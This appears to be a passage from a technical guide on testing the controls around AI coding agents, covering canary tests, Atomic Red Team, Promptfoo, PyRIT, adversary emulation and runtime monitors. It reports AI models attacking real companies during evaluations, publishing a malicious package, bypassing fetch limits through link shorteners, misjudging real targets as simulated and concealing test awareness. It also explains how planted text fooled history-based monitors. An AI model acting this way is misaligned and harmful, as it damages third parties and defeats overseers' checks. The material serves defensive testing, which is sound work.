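The researcher acknowledged the test's limits. The fake passwords did not have the format of real keys, so the tool might still have had a filter for realistic ones. Git tracked the secrets file in these runs, so they don't show what would happen to files that developers exclude from Git. The captures show that xAI received and stored the data, but not that it trained models on it.

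Grok Build had a setting called "Improve the model" that a user could easily have mistaken for a control on uploads. With the setting off, the tool still uploaded the whole repository. After the findings came out, xAI added a privacy option. The researcher also tested this option against captured traffic and found that it controls how xAI retains data, not what the tool sends.

xAI's change on its own servers appeared to stop the uploads without users installing an update, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), which uses the company's newer name. Musk promised to delete all the data already uploaded. Axios noted that it remained unclear how customers could verify this, and that developers might still need to replace any real credentials in their repositories.

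The company also published the tool's source code under an open licence (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*), so outsiders can now inspect what the program on their machine is able to send. But the code doesn't show what the program will do, because xAI can change the setting on its servers without anyone installing anything. Roy and Narang report that the uploads were still off when the researcher tested again in July. That test is better evidence than the announcement, at least for the day it took place.

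### Evaluations with an unnoticed internet connection

One harmless request to an outside server might have prevented a series of incidents at Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, the company ran cybersecurity evaluations in environments it believed had no internet access. Some did have access, and nobody noticed until July.

The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but put no limits on where the model could look. A misconfiguration had left internet access open in environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds such evaluations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew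 about it. To measure what the models could do, the evaluations ran them without the misuse safeguards of Anthropic's public products, so safety depended heavily on keeping the environments isolated.

Anthropic discovered the problem because of an incident at OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. In 141,006 runs, it found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April.

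Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same exercise, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company, obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

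In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target. It scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

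The July review missed a fourth incident. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic explained that it had used an AI agent to search the transcripts quickly, and the agent had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. In one run, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

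That brought the total to seven runs and moved the earliest known incident back by about three months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This turned up no other cases of similar or worse severity.

In six of 141,006 runs, a model used the connection to break into real systems. This figure does not measure how well the environments were isolated. A canary request would have revealed the open connection in any affected environment, even if the model never used it. It would also have revealed it before an exercise began, whereas the transcript review came months after the first incident. Anthropic wrote that carefully validating every internet path before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

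The models' own judgments could not replace such a test. The internal research model spent significant time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a full replica. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. A tester with a server outside the environment could have seen that the connection was real, because the request would have reached that server.

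Monitoring that relies on the model's account can make the same mistake. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they judged the environment to be simulated based on that reasoning. The absence of outside complaints also didn't show that nothing had gone wrong. In July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

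Whether a test could have found the fault depends on the kind of failure. OpenAI's models got through a barrier by exploiting a flaw that nobody knew about, and an ordinary canary request would probably have shown that barrier working. In Anthropic's case there was no barrier, and a simple attempt can reveal that kind of fault. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction explaining that the models did not "escape" their environment, because a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected.

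In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, though it still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even the newer models' rate is far too high for an operator to rely on the isolation without checking it.

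### What Anthropic now asks before a run

In its post of 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows internally.

By default, a cybersecurity evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. Its only outside connection should be to the model's API, which the harness uses to reach the model, and the API keys should stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation.

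A canary test can check network isolation with two requests. The request to an outside server must fail, and the permitted request to the model's API must succeed. If both fail, the network may be broken rather than isolated. Repeating the test before each evaluation can catch configuration changes made since the last one.

Anthropic also asks for a more demanding test before an evaluation. The model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This can reveal a flaw that no one thought to write a canary for. But it takes more work, and if the model finds nothing, it may just have missed a flaw on that attempt.

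Evaluators should also confirm that the exercise has a solution. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to complete the task and become more likely to go outside the permitted scope. The first and third incidents both began when a model had trouble reaching its intended target.

The prompt should state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope, and it should phrase the limits as instructions. Anthropic recommends, for example, "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The latter is a claim about the environment, and if it is false, it gives the model a reason to interpret a real website as part of the simulation. An instruction applies whether or not the connection is open, but it isn't a control, so it can't replace the check on the network.

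For evaluations that need internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope.

These checks are needed beyond one partner. Anthropic reviewed transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden external resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. A partner's commitment to verify isolation is only a statement of intent, much like a policy file. Anthropic would learn more from the result of each check, including the time, the environment and what the outside server received.

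### What one stopped attempt leaves open

On 9 October, Anthropic published further examples of its models doing things they should not have done. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

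Some of the cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company considers the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and says that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

The link-shortening cases show how a canary test can mislead. If a tester requests a forbidden address through the fetch tool and the tool blocks it, the test shows only that the tool blocks that form of the address. The agent may still be able to reach the same page another way.

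Anthropic went beyond correcting one tool and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that the cut will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. The cut also makes testing simpler, because any request that reaches an outside server is a failure. If an agent may visit most of the web but not certain parts of it, the tester has to choose which of a very large number of forbidden requests to try.

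If the upload in a canary test arrives, the company knows that its controls failed to stop it, but a blocked upload shows only that one path was closed at one time. The agent might still reach the same host with another tool or from another machine, or reach a different host that someone added to the list by mistake. The blocked path may also reopen after the next update.

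## Libraries of small single-technique tests

A canary upload tests one path, so an operator who wants to check many paths needs many test actions. Security teams have shared such actions for years, along with a common list of attacker techniques.

### ATT&CK and Atomic Red Team

The list is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Each technique has a number and belongs to a "tactic", the attacker's goal at that stage. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol* (2017) describes technique T1048, in which attackers send data out over a different channel from the one they use to control the machine. They can do this with curl, an ordinary program for transferring data. The coding agent in the running example could easily use curl for its upload.

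Entries can also include real cases, mitigations and detection advice. MITRE bases its lists of the techniques particular attacker groups use solely on public reporting (Nickels, 2021, *Getting Started with ATT&CK*), so a group may use techniques that are missing from its page.

Atomic Red Team is an open library of tests arranged by ATT&CK technique. The security company Red Canary supports it, and anyone can contribute. Each test is a small script that carries out one technique, usually with harmless data. According to Red Canary's *Test your endpoint and identity security with open source tools*, a test runs in less than five minutes.

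### One test, field by field

One test in Atomic Red Team's *T1560.001* compresses two log files into a zip archive. Attackers often compress stolen files before sending them out. MITRE ATT&CK's *Archive Collected Data* (2020) gives the 2025 wiper attacks in Poland as an example. The test does no harm because the archive stays on the machine.

| Field | In this test | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
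| Technique number | T1560.001 | Links the result to the ATT&CK entry, so that teams can compare results |
| Platform | Linux and macOS | Tells the operator where the command should work |
| Inputs | The files to compress, by default two records of logins | Lets the operator change the files without rewriting the test |
| Prerequisites | The files exist and the zip program is installed | Distinguishes a missing part from a block |
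| Command | Compress the files into data.zip in the user's home folder | Makes the action the same on every run |
| Cleanup | Delete data.zip | Returns the machine to its starting state |

A test's platform is the system it acts on, which may differ from the one where the operator types. Red Canary clarified this because contributors disagreed about tests run from a Windows workstation against a remote Linux machine. The correct platform for those tests is Linux. By the same rule, if a developer on a Mac uses a coding agent that runs its commands in a Linux container, the operator needs a Linux test.

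Cleanup affects test results. If yesterday's data.zip is still there, an operator who checks only whether the file exists will think today's run succeeded, even if a control stopped it. Atomic Red Team's *Contributing* page asks test authors to write cleanup commands that can be run repeatedly without errors and that do not delete the test's prerequisites. It also asks them to describe the expected output, which the operator can compare with the actual result.

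### When a failed set-up looks like a block

If the zip program is missing, the command returns an error and no archive appears. A control that stopped the command could produce the same result. The prerequisite check should prevent this confusion. The operator runs it first and, if it fails, installs the missing part or discards the run.

The check in the zip test is faulty, however. It should confirm that the number of files is greater than zero, but it uses a plain ">" inside single square brackets. There, the shell sends output to a file named "0" instead of comparing numbers, so the check passes even when there are no files to compress. It also passes when zip is missing, because the shell then has no path to examine and treats the remaining text as true.

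The test's default inputs can trigger this fault on Ubuntu. They name the two log files with a shorthand in braces, which Ubuntu's default script shell does not expand, so the zip program looks for a single file that doesn't exist. The operator sees a passed check, an error and no archive, even if the machine has no controls. Running the test once without the control and checking for the archive would expose the problem.

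The programs that run atomic tests don't necessarily catch such failures either. The *Atomic Red Team* page in the manual for Cryton, a tool that automates attacks, includes sample output from a test that tries to change a file's permissions. The file does not exist, so the command fails with exit code 1, but the output still ends with "Done executing test" and Cryton gives the result as "ok". That result therefore doesn't show that the action worked or that a control stopped it.

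### The operator has to judge the defence

Atomic Red Team runs the action but does not assess whether the defence worked. The code for the project's own runner, on the software site PowerShell Gallery, defines test fields that include a name, description, platforms, inputs, prerequisites and a command, but no field for whether a control worked.

Splunk, which makes security-monitoring software, ran six tests of ways for a program to start automatically with Windows. A 2020 log in its *Atomic Red Team* dataset records "Successful Execution" for four of them and "Return value unclear" for the other two. If a control was supposed to block the four actions that succeeded, it failed. The log doesn't show whether anything raised an alert.

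Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team* (2024) describes the library's main purpose as testing detection, meaning whether monitoring products produce useful records of an attack. Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team FAQ* (2025) calls it an "alert validation tool" and leaves verifying blocks to penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Atomic Red Team's *Getting started* guide tells users to note what their security product collected, not whether the action took effect.

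An operator can still use the same tests to check blocking, but has to record whether the control stopped the action, only detected it, or did neither. For the zip test, the operator has to look for both data.zip and an alert. If neither is there, the operator needs to investigate further, since the control may have blocked the action without raising an alert, or the test may be broken.

The operator should also decide before each test which outcome is correct. Coding agents routinely compress files, so a control that stopped the zip test might cause more trouble than it prevented. The only mitigation in MITRE ATT&CK's *Archive Collected Data* entry is an audit for unauthorised compression programs, and the rest of its advice concerns detection. "Only detected" may be the best possible result for this test, though it would be a failure for an upload to an unlisted host.

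Atomic Red Team's *T1048.002* test is close to that upload. It uses curl to send a harmless file to file.io, a public file-sharing site. On Windows, the command has curl ignore certificate problems, which removes one accidental cause of failure. But the prerequisite check confirms only that the file exists, so an outage at the site could still look like a block.

For the running example, the company would adapt this into a canary test by using the agent's shell tool to send the file to an unlisted server that the company owns.

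### The Cloud Security Alliance's test categories

Atomic Red Team's tests act on operating systems and cloud services. Attackers can also try to manipulate an agent's goals, memories and tools. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, explains how to test these in its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). Red teaming means simulating attacks on a system to find its weaknesses.

The guide has 12 test categories, which the summary page *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* describes:

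- taking control of an agent or expanding its permissions
- removing the human checker from the process
- interfering with physical and other critical systems
- changing the agent's goals or instructions
- exploiting its hallucinations
- spreading damage from one compromised agent to other systems
- poisoning its knowledge base
- manipulating its memory and context
- exploiting communication among several agents
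- exhausting its computing resources
- compromising its suppliers and software dependencies
- making its actions untraceable

Some of the procedures test controls directly. For example, testers send malicious commands to the interface that controls an agent and check whether it accepts them, or use a deliberately compromised agent's credentials to see which other systems they can reach. The suggested measures include how long it takes to detect and block unauthorised access, and how many malicious actions go undetected.

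These are procedures for a skilled tester, who still has to choose the command, the starting state and the expected result. Two teams could follow the same step and run quite different tests. An atomic test leaves the tester fewer choices, which makes its results easier to compare.

### PyRIT and what the model says

A year later, the Alliance examined how well PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source Python Risk Identification Toolkit, could carry out this kind of testing. PyRIT sends adversarial prompts to a model, can adjust them over several turns based on the model's replies, and uses a scorer to grade those replies. It has no official library of attack patterns, so users have to supply their own.

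According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), PyRIT does not natively provide "system-level enforcement validation", meaning it doesn't check whether anything outside the model would stop a forbidden action. It can test how a model describes using a tool, but can't observe the tool calls themselves. Telling the model in a prompt that it has become an administrator doesn't change anyone's permissions.

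The Alliance's test plan for tool misuse has 20 prompts, one of which asks the model to disable the machine's firewall. A second model grades each reply only on whether it indicates a refusal. In the plan's sample results, the model refuses 19 prompts and gives one ambiguous answer, for a refusal rate of 95% and an "exploit success rate" of 0%.

Neither figure depends on a firewall, so two companies using the same model would get the same score even if only one had a working firewall. If the model had replied "Done, the firewall is off", the plan would have counted a successful exploit even though nothing had happened. The score is useful only for estimating how often a model might attempt a forbidden action.

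An atomic test, by contrast, leaves a result on the machine that the operator can inspect, but it can't show whether an agent would ever attempt the action, because it runs the command without involving a model. To connect an agent's attempt to its result, a tester using PyRIT would have to add records from the agent's harness or a simulated environment, as the Alliance suggests.

### Promptfoo's tests for coding agents

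Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool that OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide recommends, comes closer to testing controls. Its tests come from plugins, which generate malicious inputs aimed at particular weaknesses. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* page counts 157 plugins. Many test what a model will say, but Promptfoo's *Coding Agent Plugins* describes 13 that give tasks to a real coding agent working in a repository. They cover actions such as reading or writing files outside the permitted folder and weakening the tests that check the agent's work.

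The plugin for network access is the most relevant to the running example. The tester sets up a "trap", a server that the agent must not contact, and makes sure its log is empty. Promptfoo then gives the agent a plausible engineering task that involves contacting the server. The test fails if the trap's log records a request, or if the agent's own records show a command directed at the trap, even if the request never arrived.

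A "fail" can therefore mean that the control worked, and a "pass" can mean that nobody tested it.

| What the agent did | Promptfoo's result | What the test shows about the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| It declined to make the upload | Pass | Nothing |
| It tried, and the proxy stopped the request | Fail | The proxy worked |
| It tried, and the file reached the trap | Fail | The proxy did not stop the upload |

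This scoring makes sense for a tool that tests the model and the harness together. An operator who wants to know about the proxy has to open the failed results and check the trap's log. Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Coding Agents* recommends sorting failures in a similar way, into those that call for changes to the model, those that call for stronger controls, those that are hard to interpret because the agent's records are incomplete, and false failures caused by contamination from an earlier test's data.

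The guide also distinguishes "unsafe willingness" from an exploit confirmed by records of the action. An agent that offers to include a password file in its report has shown willingness. If the records show that it read the file, the tester has much better evidence of an exploit. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* adds that an agent's final answer may be safe even when its earlier steps were not.

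Promptfoo has counterparts to an atomic test's prerequisites and cleanup. If a task mentions an archive, the tester should put a real archive in the repository. Otherwise the test may show only that the agent would have gone ahead if the file had existed. Each test should also start with a fresh copy of the repository, because a fake secret left over from one test can turn up in the next and look like a leak.

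A company that runs only Promptfoo's "core" collection, which the guide suggests for a first pass, will not run the network test. The collection contains five of the 13 plugins and omits those for network access and for writing outside the permitted folder.

The results are also less repeatable than those of an atomic test. Promptfoo uses a model to generate the tasks, the agent may respond differently each time, and another model grades the cases that fixed checks can't settle. Strands Agents, a toolkit with similar tests, warns users that a pass "is evidence, not a guarantee." Fixed checks, such as whether the trap's log is empty, remove the uncertainty of a model's grading, but the agent may still try different things in each run.

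None of these projects is an established equivalent of Atomic Red Team for agents, with small, fixed actions that operators can run against an agent's controls regardless of what the model decides. The Alliance's guide provides procedures, PyRIT requires users to supply the attacks, and Promptfoo generates its tasks. Red Canary's *Atomic Newsletter* (2026) announced a server that connects Atomic Red Team to AI models, but its purpose is to help security teams use the existing tests, not to test agents' controls. The 15 test actions that Toyoda and colleagues ran against an agent's controls are closer to Atomic Red Team's format, but they come from one research project.

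### Known commands and isolated steps

Small fixed tests take little effort to run, so testers can run them on every kind of machine where an agent works. Because the command stays the same, a changed result probably means that the control or the machine has changed. When a test fails, testers also have relatively few rules to examine. When an action is blocked, they may still need to find out which control blocked it. Promptfoo describes an agent with a content filter followed by a check on the user's privileges. Every blocked attempt looked the same from outside, and only the step-by-step records showed which of the two had stopped it.

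The fixed command is also a weakness, because a product can detect the test instead of the technique, as antivirus scanners do with the EICAR file. Atomic Red Team's *FAQs* call it "possible, if not probable" that antivirus vendors could use the project to build weak detections. For instance, a product could raise an alert about any program that runs from the library's default folder.

Rule writers know the tests. Splunk's *Detection* page for uploads with curl lists the identifier of a specific atomic test, "Curl Upload File", and the index *Find sigma rule* pairs the same test with a public detection rule. Using the tests this way is reasonable, since rule writers need something to try their rules on. But an alert on the published test is weak evidence of how the rule handles a variation.

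Atomic Red Team's main remedy is to change the inputs, such as the download address. Changing them matters little for a proxy that checks only the destination, but much more for permission rules that match a command's text or guardrails that look for suspicious content.

A good detector can also fail to alert on an atomic test. Red Canary tunes its detectors to check which program started which, along with surrounding activity, so that routine administration doesn't trigger them. A single test may lack that context, so a missing alert is weaker evidence of a fault than an upload that reached its destination.

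Controls that pass each test individually may still allow a harmful sequence of actions. Suppose the company's controls stop the agent from uploading a file to an unlisted host and from reading files outside the repository. The agent could still add an automated job to the repository that uploads the file the next time the company builds its software. The agent is allowed to read the file, edit the repository and save the change to the company's code server, and the upload happens later on a different machine. Promptfoo has a plugin for this case. Testers can also run atomic tests back to back, although Atomic Red Team acknowledges that some of what human attackers do, such as exploiting previously unknown flaws, can't be scripted.

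## Emulating a whole attack

Adversary emulation tests controls against a sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. Testers choose an attacker described in public reports, turn those reports into an ordered plan and carry it out under supervision. They note the step, if any, at which a control stopped them.

### From threat reports to a plan

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre linked to MITRE, maintains a public library of emulation plans. The library began in September 2020 with a plan for FIN6, a criminal group that had stolen an estimated $400 million using credit card data, according to MITRE's *Center for Threat-Informed Defense Releases FIN6 Adversary Emulation Plan*. The Center's *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020) lists 11 full plans, each following one group from first access to data theft. A company would normally pick a group that attacks its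 industry or the systems it uses.

MITRE also publishes the plans behind its product evaluations. According to its *ATT&CK Evaluations Library Overview*, each plan starts with a summary of public reports on the attack group being emulated, with citations, followed by an outline of the attack and step-by-step procedures. Testers can run the procedures from start to finish or one at a time. They use a plan in what MITRE's *Ransomware Protections Micros* calls a purple team operation, where the people playing the attackers work alongside the defenders.

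The order of the steps is partly guesswork. When MITRE wrote its first prototype plan, for a group called APT3, it found many reports on malware but few on how attackers link one technique to the next. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* says the team filled this gap from its general experience of simulated attacks and gave testers some latitude in how to carry out each step. A company that stops the whole plan has therefore stopped a reasonable reconstruction of the group's behavior, which may be different next time.

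All 11 full plans imitate human groups, so a company worried about its own coding agent would have to write a plan itself. It could draw on the 2026 incidents at AISI and Anthropic, because both organisations had transcripts of what the agents did and in what order. Reports on human attackers often lack that detail.

In a short plan for the running example, the agent reads a credentials file outside the repository, compresses it, and uploads the archive to an unlisted host. As in a canary test, the credentials are fake and the company owns the host.

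### Caldera

Caldera is an open-source tool, developed by MITRE, that automates adversary emulation. It has a central server, with plugins for extra features. The server sends instructions to small programs on the machines under test. Caldera's documentation calls these programs "agents", but they are not AI agents.

Caldera joined the Apache Software Foundation's incubator for new open-source projects on 19 December 2025. The foundation's *Apache Caldera (Incubating)* (2025) describes the tool mainly as a way to evaluate detections. As with atomic tests, an operator who wants to know whether a control blocked an action still has to check whether the action took effect.

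In Caldera, an "ability" is a single action and an "adversary" is a collection of abilities. Caldera's *Learning the terminology*, a page from an older version of the manual, explains that users can group abilities into phases, which run in order. Within a phase, a component called the planner sets the order based on the information gathered so far in the operation. An ability may also need a fact, such as a file's location, that an earlier ability must find.

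This makes the emulation more realistic, since a real intruder also reacts to what they find. But it makes results harder to compare, because runs on slightly different machines can take different paths. A tester who wants the same order every time can put one ability in each phase.

### What an early block hides

If a control stops an early step, the emulated attacker never reaches the later ones. In Caldera, for instance, an ability that needs a file's location can't run if a control blocked the search for that file. The tester then learns nothing about the controls on those later steps.

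Suppose the company runs its three-step plan twice, the first time from the beginning. Before the second run, the tester puts the fake credentials in the repository, as though the agent had already obtained them.

| Step | Run from the beginning | Run with the file already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Read the credentials | The permission rule blocks it | Skipped |
| Compress the file | Not attempted | Succeeds, as it should |
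| Upload the archive to the unlisted host | Not attempted | The archive arrives, because the proxy's rule is in log-only mode |

After the first run, the company could truthfully report that it had stopped the attack, but not that all its controls had worked or that it had blocked the two steps that never happened. The second run shows that only one of the two controls the company thought were working actually worked.

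Testers have dealt with this problem in two ways. One is to continue the attack after a block as if the block had not happened. SC Media described this approach in MITRE's product evaluations, where each segment of an attack started as if the previous one had succeeded, so a product that blocked an early segment was still tested on the later ones.

The other approach is to break the attack into micro-emulations. MITRE defines a micro-emulation as a short sequence of related techniques that attackers commonly use together. Its ransomware micro-emulations begin after the attacker has got past the usual preventive measures. MITRE built each one to stand alone, so a block in one does not affect the next.

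Micro-emulations are also cheaper. *Micro Emulation Plans* (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2023) describes full plans as potentially "cost prohibitive and very complex to execute", and offers the smaller ones to organisations that have no team to simulate attacks. The centre's library lists 12 of these smaller plans. The one on data exfiltration covers finding, gathering, archiving and removing sensitive files, which is close to the plan in the running example.

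A control may be right to allow some micro-emulations. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* points out that archiving files and then sending them out is not always malicious. A coding agent does this when it publishes a software package to a permitted registry. The company's test should therefore send the files to an unlisted host, where the control should clearly block the transfer.

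A tester who places the credentials in the repository is assuming that the agent could have obtained them. A hole that appears only under that assumption may not be exploitable in practice, but it is still worth fixing if the company was relying on the proxy as a second layer.

### Rules that remember earlier calls

Sequences matter more for agents than the upload example suggests, because some harmful sequences consist entirely of calls that look ordinary. An agent that handles payments may transfer money routinely. Whether a transfer is legitimate can depend on where the agent got the account number, so a rule that examines only the transfer can miss a harmful one.

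*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much memory helps by feeding recorded tool calls from three existing collections to a monitoring program, MonPoly, without running any agent. AgentDojo contains runs in which an agent does office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some with malicious instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. STAC contains 483 attack chains in which each call looks harmless until the last. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents' behaviour, each labelled safe or unsafe.

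The monitor applied five general rules. Each required an approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out or changing a device's settings. In logical notation, the rule for deletions is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)),

where □ means "at every point in the record" and ◆ means "at some earlier point".

In AgentDojo's runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 1,931 of 6,680 attacks had succeeded, and at least one rule fired on 1,354 of those (70.1%). The rules also fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). On STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful step in 347 chains (71.8%). Three other monitoring programs flagged the same number, which is good evidence that MonPoly applied the rules correctly but little evidence about whether the rules are useful. STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

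On R-Judge, the rules flagged only 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of 270 safe ones (16.3%). Most of the unsafe records are harmful because of what the text contains, such as a privacy leak or dangerous advice, and rules about types of action can't detect that.

These headline figures come almost entirely from checks on single calls, even though the rules refer to earlier events. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the approval condition was never met and every risky action triggered its rule. The researchers acknowledge that a simple list of keywords would have given the same results.

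Two narrower rules provide better evidence for memory. One fired on a transfer only if the payee had not appeared earlier in the account data. The other fired on an email only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in a directory field, such as a contact or meeting participant.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, any financial action | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
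| Banking, transfer to an unfamiliar payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Office tasks, any sending or sharing | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Office tasks, email to an unfamiliar recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

Some drop in both columns was expected, because the narrower rules can fire only where the broader ones already do, so the useful result is the size of each drop. In banking, memory removed nearly half of the false alarms and lost about a ninth of the detections. The samples of harmless runs are small, but the direction held across models. Across 700 harmless banking runs pooled from all the available models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms.

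An attacker can also fool a rule that depends on history by planting text in that history. When the researchers planted text that made an attacker's account or address look familiar, the narrower rules stopped flagging 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the office runs that they had flagged before. The researchers then changed the rules to trust a name only if it came back from a lookup that the agent itself had made. After that change, none of the planted text worked, and the rules flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before. The two versions of the rules gave identical results on the original recordings, so an operator who replays only ordinary traffic can't tell them apart.

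The study also had a control that failed silently. The monitor identified approvals by looking for word fragments in tool names, including "ack", for "acknowledge". Because "Slack" contains "ack", the monitor treated tools for inviting and removing Slack users as approvals, which switched off the rules for the rest of the run. Correcting this and a related error raised the share of successful attacks that the rules flagged from 61.6% to 70.1%. Replaying known attacks is a good way to find such mistakes, since reading the rule would probably not have revealed them.

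A control can block a harmful call only if the warning comes before the call runs. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, which is soon enough if the control holds each call until it has a decision. In the remaining 29.9%, no rule fired.

None of these figures is a block rate, because the monitor read recordings and had no actions to stop. The recordings also can't show what an agent would have tried next if an action had been blocked. They lack timestamps, so they can't be used to test rules such as "the approval must be less than a day old". Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules, which raised false alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs, are suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking. The detailed results come from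 a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and current agents may combine their tools differently.

### A live model as the tester

An operator could instead give a live model a forbidden goal and see what the controls do. A model can change its approach when a control blocks it and find routes that nobody wrote into a plan, but it may also refuse to attempt the goal.

In AISI's simulated sandbox test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model refused in 64% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Only the other 36% of runs could provide any evidence about the controls.

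A model may also recognise that it is in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, in 96% of runs in one AISI pre-deployment test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was, or how often the thought changed what it did.

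Anthropic has tried to measure that link by examining the model's internal state. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An operator needs that information to interpret a live-model test.

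A model that suspects a test may behave more cautiously than it would in real use and never attempt the forbidden action, or it may act more freely because it believes that nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

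Reading a model's output for mentions of a test is not a reliable way to check whether it has recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

A model that suspects it is being tested is a much bigger problem for judging the model than for judging a proxy. Once the model sends the upload, the proxy's decision depends on the destination, regardless of what the model believes. The suspicion still affects which actions the model attempts, and therefore which controls get tested.

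### Replaying fixed tool calls

To test the controls alone, a tester can send a whole list of calls through the agent's normal enforcement points without using the model, as in a canary test with a fixed tool call.

The tools run during an emulated attack, whereas in the replay by Kekatos and colleagues the monitor only read a record. The tester can therefore check whether the file arrived, but the test environment needs the same precautions as a canary test.

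Fixed calls can fail when they depend on one another. If the first call creates a temporary folder whose name changes between runs, a second call that uses the old name fails for a reason unrelated to any control. If a control blocks an early call, later calls that depend on it can also fail, even if no control blocks them. Starting each short sequence from a fresh copy of the environment, with the necessary files already in place, avoids most of these problems.

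If the proxy blocks the upload, a fixed list of calls ends or continues to the next call, whereas an agent might look for another route. Fixed calls therefore work well for testing a stated rule, but poorly for finding gaps that the rules together leave open.

### Letting the model probe the sandbox

Anthropic has asked its evaluation partners to have the model under test probe the sandbox for such gaps, under close supervision, before a run. It argues that cybersecurity evaluations reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators may run them thousands of times.

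A weakness that a model finds once in a thousand attempts is then likely to turn up during the evaluation, so partners should ideally probe at length beforehand.

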